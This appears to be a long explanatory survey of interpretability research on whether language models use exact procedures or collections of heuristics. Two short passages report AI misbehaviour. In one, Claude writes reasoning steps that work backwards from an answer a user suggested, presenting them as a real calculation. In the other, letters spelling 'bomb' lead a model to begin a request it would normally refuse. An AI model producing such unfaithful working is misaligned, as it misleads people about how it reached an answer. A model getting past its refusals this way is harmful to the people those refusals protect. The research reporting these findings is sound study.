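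Other models rely more on the direct route. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work in which performance fell almost threefold once researchers removed such shortcuts. In that work, models internally represented the intermediate fact when they answered in two steps, but not when the question allowed a shortcut.

According to the survey, a model that uses a real two-step procedure can still fail, in many cases because it finds the first fact too late. A program can call the same lookup twice, but a forward pass can't return to an earlier layer. If "Texas" emerges after the layers that store capitals, the model can't use those layers to look up the state's capital. Researchers corrected some of these errors by copying activity from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the layers that follow.

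A fixed number of layers can also lead a network to combine an algorithm with a heuristic. Pan and colleagues cite a small transformer trained to find paths through trees. The transformer works backwards from the goal, one level per layer, and falls back on a one-step lookahead rule when this is not enough.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Rhyming couplets can test whether a model prepares for a word it has not yet reached. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Suppressing them at other positions had no effect.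 In 25 other poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

The model therefore represents a goal and chooses earlier words to fit it, somewhat as Leela's network represents a future chess move. This takes more than a rule for predicting the next word, but it doesn't show that the model runs a general search. The candidate words could come from simple associations with sound and meaning, which is how Sodium expects language models to plan. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan in the others or their method missed it.

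The same model can also produce a word without first representing it as a whole. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to join the first letters of several words, which spelled "bomb". Separate features favoured separate letters, and the model did not represent the word as a single concept until it had written it. It began to answer a request it would normally refuse.

### Diagnosis by many rules at once

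In a medical case, Claude had to choose one more symptom to ask about. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant and had abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests. Claude asked about visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude asked about loss of appetite instead, which fits the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders it had also represented.

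So the model does take an intermediate step, the diagnosis, but it reaches it by adding up evidence. This can be a good method. If symptoms are independent once the disease is known, the exact probability calculation also adds one weight per symptom to a starting score. The method's accuracy depends on whether the weights are sound, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In another case, a man had become tired and breathless, with swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. Features for heart failure responded sensibly to the breathlessness and the ankles. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, also made the model more likely to ask about chest pain, but they received only weak input from any listed symptom. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses many heuristics in parallel, some more clinically sound than others.

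These examples are not a random sample, because the researchers' method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only a small part of the computation.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a broader division of a model's processing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They report that a small set of internal representations, the ones the model is ready to put into words, carries the intermediate steps of reasoning that the model doesn't write out and supplies them to many later computations, while most other processing is automatic. If this is right, a model could run a flexible procedure on a few intermediate results and use many narrow rules to produce and interpret them.

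### Shift ciphers and written steps

A language model can get around its limited number of layers by writing down intermediate results, because each new token starts another pass that can read everything before it. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that read the model's own earlier text, for example using "Step 4" to produce "Step 5".

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied multi-step reasoning with shift ciphers, the letter-shifting codes that Sodium and a commenter disagreed about. They had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words. For most shifts, it got none right without written steps, but when it wrote out one letter at a time, it got 32 per cent right on average.

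A model that follows a procedure but makes occasional mistakes should do worse when the procedure has more steps. Accuracy did fall as the shift grew from 1 to 12, and it rose again as the shift approached 25, since undoing a shift of 25 is the same as moving forward one place. GPT-4 also often moved a letter the right number of places in the wrong direction, which looks like a mistake in carrying out a procedure.

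Accuracy spiked at the familiar shift of 13, known as rot-13, although it takes the most steps. Memorised rules would produce such a spike. Accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 26 per cent for nonsense strings to 70 per cent for common words.

GPT-4's final answer did not always match the letters it had written. With common words and rot-13, it gave the right word after writing at least one wrong letter in 55 of 100 cases, compared with 34 at a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot-13 the model had a second, memorised route from the coded word to the answer. The written steps still mattered, because GPT-4 did about as badly as with no steps when told to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk instead.

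GPT-4 was almost perfect when the same problem used numbers instead of letters. It could do the required arithmetic, but how reliably it did so depended on how the problem was written.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained specifically to reason, was less sensitive than earlier models to how common a task or answer was, but the effect remained. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of tasks unless the problems were hard. Even where accuracy was nearly identical, it sometimes wrote far more before answering the rare version.

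Language models have since overcome these failures. They have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which requires long chains of correct steps. But a proof is valid if each line follows from earlier ones, however the model came up with that line. A systematic procedure and a rule of thumb about what usually works can suggest the same next step, so a valid proof doesn't show which one the model used.

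Written steps can also misrepresent the computation behind them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. The model could not compute the cosine. It worked backwards instead, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the suggested answer changed, the written steps changed to match. But on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model's features showed a real calculation, and a wrong suggestion did not change the result.

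### Inside models trained to reason

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a model for a correct final answer after it has written out its working. Researchers have begun to examine what this training changes inside the model.

In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model, on puzzles about moving stacked blocks. One version kept the same rules but replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, so that "pick up" became "attack". QwQ solved 96 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and about a third of the renamed ones. Qwen2.5-32B, a standard model of the same size, solved 21 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

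As QwQ wrote, its vectors for "attack" and other words substituted for "pick up" became more similar, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then added vectors from late in successful solutions to the early stages of new ones. Accuracy rose to as much as 43 per cent, and vectors averaged over many sets of names worked best. The model was therefore using a representation of what the action does, separate from the word for it. A general procedure would need such a representation.

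QwQ's accuracy varied from 5 to 47 per cent with the choice of words. It did worst when the words suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting. A procedure that depended only on the rules would not be affected by the wording. QwQ's base model formed similar vectors when given the same text, so QwQ's further training seems mainly to have taught it to write enough text for these vectors to develop.

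A model can also form a suitable representation and fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned random words to the squares of a grid and showed models the words along long walks between neighbouring squares. The models' vectors for the words came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked for the next case. Open models mostly failed, reaching about 40 per cent accuracy at best on the smaller grid. Some passed 75 per cent when the prompt stated the coordinates, which shows that they could learn the rule. The most advanced reasoning models did better at the original task but were still unreliable.

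Reinforcement learning can raise scores without producing the concepts a person would expect. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to play noughts and crosses. The trained models chose the best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions, compared with at most 8 per cent for untrained models answering in the same format. In the best model, training mainly strengthened the representation of how far the game had progressed, which is obvious from the prompt. Representations of forced blocks and winning threats remained much less prominent.

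The models picked corresponding moves only about 57 per cent of the time on boards that were rotations or reflections of each other. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because positions often have several equally good moves and a perfect player could choose differently among them. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the prompt drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words, which is clearer evidence.

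## Which kind of solution does gradient descent favour?

Gradient descent lowers a loss that depends mainly on a network's outputs, so different internal methods that produce the same outputs score about equally well. A large network usually has many weight settings that fit the training data equally well. Some may implement a compact procedure and others a collection of narrow rules. Researchers on both sides use simplicity to explain which kind training finds, but they mean different things by it.

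### Simple functions fill more of parameter space

One argument that gradient descent favours compact solutions starts with what a network computes before training. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns a yes or no to each, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers drew the weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

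If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never have appeared twice. In fact, some appeared over and over, and those had short descriptions. A curve fitted to the counts implies that the most common function takes up about one draw in 89, and that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The pattern matches a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability of drawing function f, K(f) is an estimate of the length of its shortest description, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit in K(f) therefore lowers the upper bound on P(f) by the same factor.

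Valle Pérez and colleagues extend their argument from random weights to trained ones by assuming that gradient descent lands almost uniformly among the weight settings that fit the training data. It would then usually find a simple function, because most of those settings produce simple functions. The assumption is informal, and a bias towards simple functions helps only when the true function is simple. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that accounts of this type define simplicity for individual models but do not prove that simpler models generalise better.

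The argument is also about which function a network learns, not how the network computes it. Column subtraction and the table of 45,451 answers compute the same function on numbers up to 300, so a bias towards that function would not determine which of the two a network uses.

### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that compute the same function differently. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so its outputs across all pixels form a picture, in this case a skull. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software bred new networks from their choices. The researchers trained the other from random weights, using gradient descent to reproduce the same picture.

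The two skulls look identical. In the Picbreeder network, symmetric patterns appear in early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight might open the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. In the network trained by gradient descent, the patterns form a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing any weight distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network represents one concept several times in unconnected pieces (fractured) and things that should be independent affect each other (entangled).

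They suspect that the order of learning matters. Picbreeder's users found a symmetric shape, then a face, and only later a skull, whereas the network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start. A language model is likewise trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, so it may learn separate arithmetic rules for calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

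A single picture is weak evidence about language models, and the researchers present their claim as a hypothesis. They say that training on many skulls might lead a network to discover symmetry. Part of their evidence from language models is that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it uses one method or that its separate methods cover more cases. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months and hours, which is evidence against a complete fracture, at least for small sums.

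*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organised representations are rare among those that solve a given problem. This is compatible with the finding of Valle Pérez and colleagues, because simple functions can fill most of parameter space even if well-organised ways of computing any one of them fill very little of it.

### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay can distinguish between methods that give the same answers, because it penalises large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this to explain grokking. Training with weight decay minimises

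prediction loss + ½ · α · (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. A network that already answers every training question correctly can still lower its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher logits, but this takes larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose a memorising circuit needs squared weights totalling 400 to reach a certain logit, and a generalising circuit needs 100. Replacing the memorising circuit would leave the training answers as they were and cut the penalty by three quarters.

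On this account, grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and gradient descent then gradually shifts weight to the generalising one. Varma and colleagues tested this account in a simulation with two adjustable lookup tables. The delay in generalising disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn, and the network never generalised when the generalising table was less efficient.

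The theory also predicts how much data the switch requires. A memorising circuit must store each additional training question, so it needs larger weights to reach the same logits. The rotation method for modular addition handles new questions with no extra weight. Memorising therefore needs less weight than the rotation method on very small datasets and more on large ones, and at some critical dataset size the two circuits are equally efficient.

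To test this, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general method did not. The researchers then trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 questions, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended up with middling test accuracy long after they had learned the training questions, including one at 83 per cent. This suggests that the two circuits jointly determined the output. Nobody had reported this behaviour before the theory led the researchers to look for it.

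Varma and colleagues point out that some networks grok without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference. Their explanation also assumes that there are no circuits between the memorising and generalising ones, and this limit matters more for the dispute over heuristics. Language models have plenty of intermediate options for arithmetic. For example, a rule for subtractions with answers from 150 to 180 covers thousands of cases, so it may be much more efficient than memorising each one. The theory does not predict that training will move on from such rules to an exact procedure.

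### The simplest feature is not the simplest solution

The case for heuristics also relies on a bias towards simplicity, but applies it to individual clues in the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) treated a clue as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate two classes. They built datasets in which several clues predicted the answer. In one, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck.

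Four standard image networks, trained on images that each combined a digit and a photograph, learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their predictions, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks could have learned to use the photographs, since one of them classified cars and trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy from the photographs alone. In a synthetic dataset, adding as many as 249 more complicated clues made no difference.

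Shah and colleagues built datasets in which a simple clue was right 95 per cent of the time and each of several more complicated clues was always right. Small networks trained on this data relied entirely on the simple clue and got about 95 per cent of test examples right. When trained without that clue, they reached 100 per cent. The datasets are artificial, but the result shows that gradient descent can settle on a crude rule even when the network could learn an exact one.

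Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a learner should give up a crude rule. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training data, which has two parts:

total length = bits to describe the model + N × (bits wasted per example)

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, and an exact procedure takes 1,000 bits and wastes nothing. The crude rule gives the shorter total up to 1,800 examples, and the exact procedure wins after that. A bias towards short descriptions can therefore produce either one, depending on the amount of data.

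Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits that networks had to classify as small or large. With little data, the networks relied on the digit's colour, an easy but unreliable clue, and with more data they switched to its shape. In another version, tiny watermarks predicted the answer better than shape did, but using them required learning many arbitrary patterns. The networks used shape when they had little data and switched to the watermarks when they had enough, so more data moved them away from the rule that would hold up in new settings. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

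In practice, the researchers estimated a model's description length from how many examples a network needs to learn it. "Simple" here therefore means learnable from few examples by that kind of network, which is not the same as having a short written description. Their theory also compares solutions that use entirely different clues, whereas real solutions share some of them.

A network can also learn a bag of heuristics one rule at a time. Each rule is simple and lowers the loss as soon as it forms, so training can add another whenever the reduction in loss outweighs the added complexity. The full set of rules may end up longer than an exact procedure, but gradient descent starts from the weights it already has. Kumar and colleagues argue that merging fractured pieces later is probably difficult, if it is possible at all.

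### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose an explanation for why the loss of language models falls so smoothly as they grow. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first. If the k-th skill is useful on a share of examples proportional to k^−(α+1), then after n skills the loss that further learning could remove is proportional to n^−α.

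They built a task with this structure from 500 small puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the sum of three particular bits out of 100 was odd or even. With α = 0.4, the tenth puzzle appeared about 25 times less often than the first. Networks learned each puzzle rather abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The theory fits a picture of large models as collections of many separate parts, but it does not imply that the parts are heuristics. A quantum can be a fact or a whole algorithm. The stronger support for heuristics comes from the Pythia language models, where the loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that most predictions draw on several skills whose effects add up, but a single skill that improved gradually would produce much the same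 pattern. The steady build-up of arithmetic rules in Pythia-6.9B also fits the theory.

The theory's predictions about timing are less secure. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes a model in which the time to learn the n-th skill grows only in proportion to n when training uses adaptive step sizes.

### Shortcuts that replace sequential steps

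Some tasks have an obvious step-by-step procedure that a transformer has too few layers to follow. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them:

new state = δ(old state, next symbol)

They proved that a transformer can reproduce any such machine on a sequence of length T with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of T. For a large class of machines, a fixed number of layers is enough. They call these solutions shortcuts, though a shortcut can be exact, like the parallel adder, rather than a rule of thumb.

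The versions that training finds are less dependable. One example is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A single layer can do this if attention adds up the ones and the MLP has learned which totals are odd, but the MLP learns this one total at a time. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of 100 random bits have more than 65 ones, so training provides little evidence about whether 80 is odd or even. The trained transformers became inaccurate when the researchers changed the share of ones, and their accuracy depended on the total. Networks that read one bit at a time and flip a stored value did not have this problem.

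These transformers therefore combined an exact step, the count, with what amounts to a lookup table, so a compact procedure and a set of rules would each describe part of what they do.

### What shifts the balance

**Data coverage.** Varma and colleagues took networks that had already learned a general method for modular addition and continued training them on a subset of the questions. When the subset was below a critical size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on the other questions fell to almost nothing. The researchers found the same sharp drop on other tasks.

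Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs for each task exceeded 99 per cent accuracy, but tasks that depend more on the order of the symbols needed deeper networks. The researchers could also recover the step-by-step procedure by having the model write down each state, which gives it extra depth, and pay more attention to recent states. Models trained this way kept perfect accuracy on longer strings and on strings with different proportions of 1s.

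**Regularisation** is any pressure on training besides fitting the data. When Varma and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, networks went back to memorising at almost exactly the same dataset size. Their theory predicts this, because weight decay penalises the memorising and generalising circuits in the same proportion. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) instead adds a term to the loss that encourages regular representations, which greatly reduced the number of steps a transformer needed to grok modular division.

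Forcing most weights to zero is a more drastic constraint. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues trained, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The circuits for simple programming tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit uses nine connections to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. Two neurons detect that a quotation mark has appeared and whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one by one.

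A small, readable circuit can still be a heuristic. Another of the circuits decides whether to close a list in Python code with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the model fails to close long nested lists properly. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can have the opposite effect, making the model use two closing brackets where one is needed. Gao and colleagues predicted these errors from the circuit, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. Sparse training made the circuit short and readable but not correct, and it takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same ability.

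**Model size.** In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) added unfamiliar tasks to the ordinary training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. The tasks appeared at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch of text to one every ten batches. One task was modular addition written in 100 arbitrary tokens, and the researchers held back half of its 10,000 questions for testing. Only the larger models that saw this task often enough learned to answer the unseen questions. These models also contained more of the Fourier features that the general method for modular addition uses.

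The researchers explain this as competition for neurons. In a simplified network that they could analyse exactly, a layer of width N keeps the N features with the highest value of

how often the task appears × how much of the task the feature accounts for

A small network uses its neurons for common tasks, and what it learns from a rare example fades before the next one arrives. This was tested in language models with another task, comparing two tokens by a hidden order. The models were trained on the same number of examples, but in bunches with long gaps between them, and performance got worse as the gaps grew. In a model with 20 million weights, updates from ordinary text often disturbed the neurons that handled the comparison, but in a model with a billion weights they hardly did.

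A larger model can therefore learn a general method for a rare task where a smaller model never would. This does not imply that a larger model will replace rules that already work. The experiments did not test that, and they did not include models near the size of today's leading systems. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model a task more often may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model bigger.

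## Do small clean models mislead us about large ones?

Nearly all the exact procedures researchers have recovered from trained networks come from small models trained on a single task. If those models are clean mainly because of how researchers chose them, they are poor evidence about language models.

Small clean models may mislead us because of the tasks researchers choose for them. Modular addition has an exact solution that fits on one line, and researchers knew this before they trained a network on it. Nobody knows a short exact rule for continuing a news story, and there may not be one. If there isn't, training cannot find one, even if it strongly favours compact procedures.

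On a small task, the training data can also cover much of the whole problem. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 per cent of all possible questions, and networks trained on too few did not generalise. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens, so any training set contains only a negligible share. The contrast is weaker for particular skills within language. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, and a model's web training data probably includes most of them many times.

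Publication also favors networks that researchers managed to understand, because a team that can't work out a network's procedure often has nothing to report. Zhong and colleagues are a partial exception, since they reported that most of their transformers did not place the numbers on circles.

### The opposite bias in large models

In large models, the same filter favours heuristics. A layer of Llama3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, which form 98 million pairs and more than 450 billion groups of three. Researchers therefore usually start by looking for single neurons that match a rule, and they can easily miss a procedure that is visible only in how thirty neurons work together. The neurons that perform addition in Llama-3.1-8B looked like separate narrow rules until Feucht and colleagues grouped them by period.

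The two biases affect different models, so they don't cancel. Researchers choose small networks where they expect an algorithm, and search large ones with tools that are best at finding single-neuron rules. They could therefore report algorithms in small models and heuristics in large ones even if both kinds of model used the same mixture of methods.

Some tools also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If a test is wrong one time in 1,000, running it on 50,000 regions will produce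 about 50 false responses.

According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, learned features and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives. Li and colleagues did part of this when they ran their Othello probes on an untrained network. The problem affects both sides of the dispute, because a researcher can read either a tidy algorithm or a tidy rule into noise.

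### What carries over from small models

Work on modular addition would lead us to expect Llama-3.1-8B to find the month six months after August by rotating around its circle of months, but the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 first. Feucht and colleagues also used probes to look for the circle in the network. They found it throughout the layers at the word that names the month. At the last position, where layer 18 combines the two inputs, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

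Llama adds with Fourier features, as the small networks do, but its other details could not have been predicted from them. Its periods follow the decimal system rather than the calendar, and it converts a sum of 14 into February in a later step. A network that only ever adds modulo 12 needs its neurons for nothing else, whereas a language model also has to do ordinary sums and can use the same neurons for both.

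Findings about simpler components seem to carry over better from small models to large ones. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, each trained from several random starting points. The heads developed in very similar ways, although their location in the network was less consistent. In larger models, this attention appeared earlier, grew faster and reached a higher peak. A small model was thus a fair guide to whether and how the component would develop. But attending to the previous token is about as simple as attention gets, and the largest of these models is about a twentieth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B.

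A small model may also lack the abilities that most need explaining. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories and built for testing interpretability methods. Its neurons specialise in surface grammar, the states of characters and simple storytelling conventions. The researchers say a model of this size cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range dependencies, though they hope a larger version could.

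### AlgZoo

Even a small network trained on a task with a short solution can be hard to read. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and must give the position of the second-largest. They keep a short list of neuron values, the state, and update it after each number:

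new state = ReLU(W · old state + v · next number)

Here W and v contain weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, further weights turn the state into a score for each position.

When the list has only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, and a network with two neurons and ten weights is enough. ARC built an ideal version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds the second minus the first and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network picks the first position.

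The trained version comes very close to this. The difference between its two scores is always a weighted difference of the two inputs. For some inputs, the two weights must be equal to give the right answer, and in those cases they agree to within about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated that the network should get about one in 13,000 lists wrong, which is very close to the measured rate.

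ARC counts that calculation as an explanation because it estimates the network's accuracy from its weights, without testing examples. To judge whether the explanation amounts to full understanding, ARC adds up how surprising the facts it relies on are. The fact that a weight is positive counts as one bit, because the weight could equally have been negative. A match to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The total for the ten-weight network is about 40 bits. ARC calls a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, and thinks this network plausibly meets that standard.

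| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy of the trained network (%) | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version (%) | State of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | 100 | full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | 99.99 | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | 99 | partial |

In the 432-weight network, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do, and all five track maximums. One holds the largest number before the most recent one, and another holds how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Two others use the maximum with one earlier number left out. Leaving out a number is useful because the maximum falls only if that number was the largest, and it then falls to the second-largest.

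ARC extended this idea into the complete hand-built procedure in the last row, but that procedure needs 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's 16 have no known counterpart in it. The five neurons that ARC could interpret have few strong connections, while most of the others are more densely connected. The bias towards simple parts therefore appears even in a network of 16 neurons.

ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as by testing it on random lists. Hilton (2026) still said in a late August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, that such networks "can be remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

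Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network has about 226,000 weights, over 500 times as many as ARC's. ARC's stricter standard explains some of the difference, but simple formulas described 433 of the 512 neurons in the modular-addition network and only 5 of the 16 in ARC's. So the networks that people understand best are unusually easy to understand, even among small ones. Nobody knows whether the rest of ARC's network follows an unfamiliar procedure or a collection of approximations, though its error rate of nearly 5 per cent counts against an exact method carried out without mistakes.

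### Cleaner neurons in large models

The evidence on the neurons of large models has moved the other way. For several years, most researchers thought these neurons were too mixed to interpret individually. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-describe a model's activity as a longer list of cleaner features.

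According to Cammarata, early measurements found few interpretable neurons. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started, also from 2023, found that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's recent model Qwen3-32B, that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

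Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After design changes that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In a small version, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while in a larger one several neurons respond to specific cars. So for this family of networks, small models are a good guide to large ones, though concepts become more specific as the model grows.

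The percentages depend on what counts as one job. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation and treats the meanings as related, but a stricter judge might count them as separate jobs. Cammarata presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis and warns against relying on a single score.

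Other studies broadly support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John".

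In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Why clean parts do not make a clean whole

These findings do not favour either picture, because neurons with understandable functions can be part of an algorithm or a bag of heuristics, as the dispute over the arithmetic neurons in Llama showed.

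The number of neurons involved is also a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neurons in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent, so the model relies mainly on a small share of them for any one token.

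A group writing as inneratom-ai tested whether this holds as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), it counted the neurons that each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. The table gives the average results per token for the smallest and largest models in each of four families that do not use mixture-of-experts layers.

| Family | Weights, smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token |
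|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. Spending one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would take more than three days for a single token. If 3 per cent of them could not be explained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, that would leave over 8,000. inneratom-ai also found that the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that every token passes through. Under the same rule for choosing neurons, the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent.

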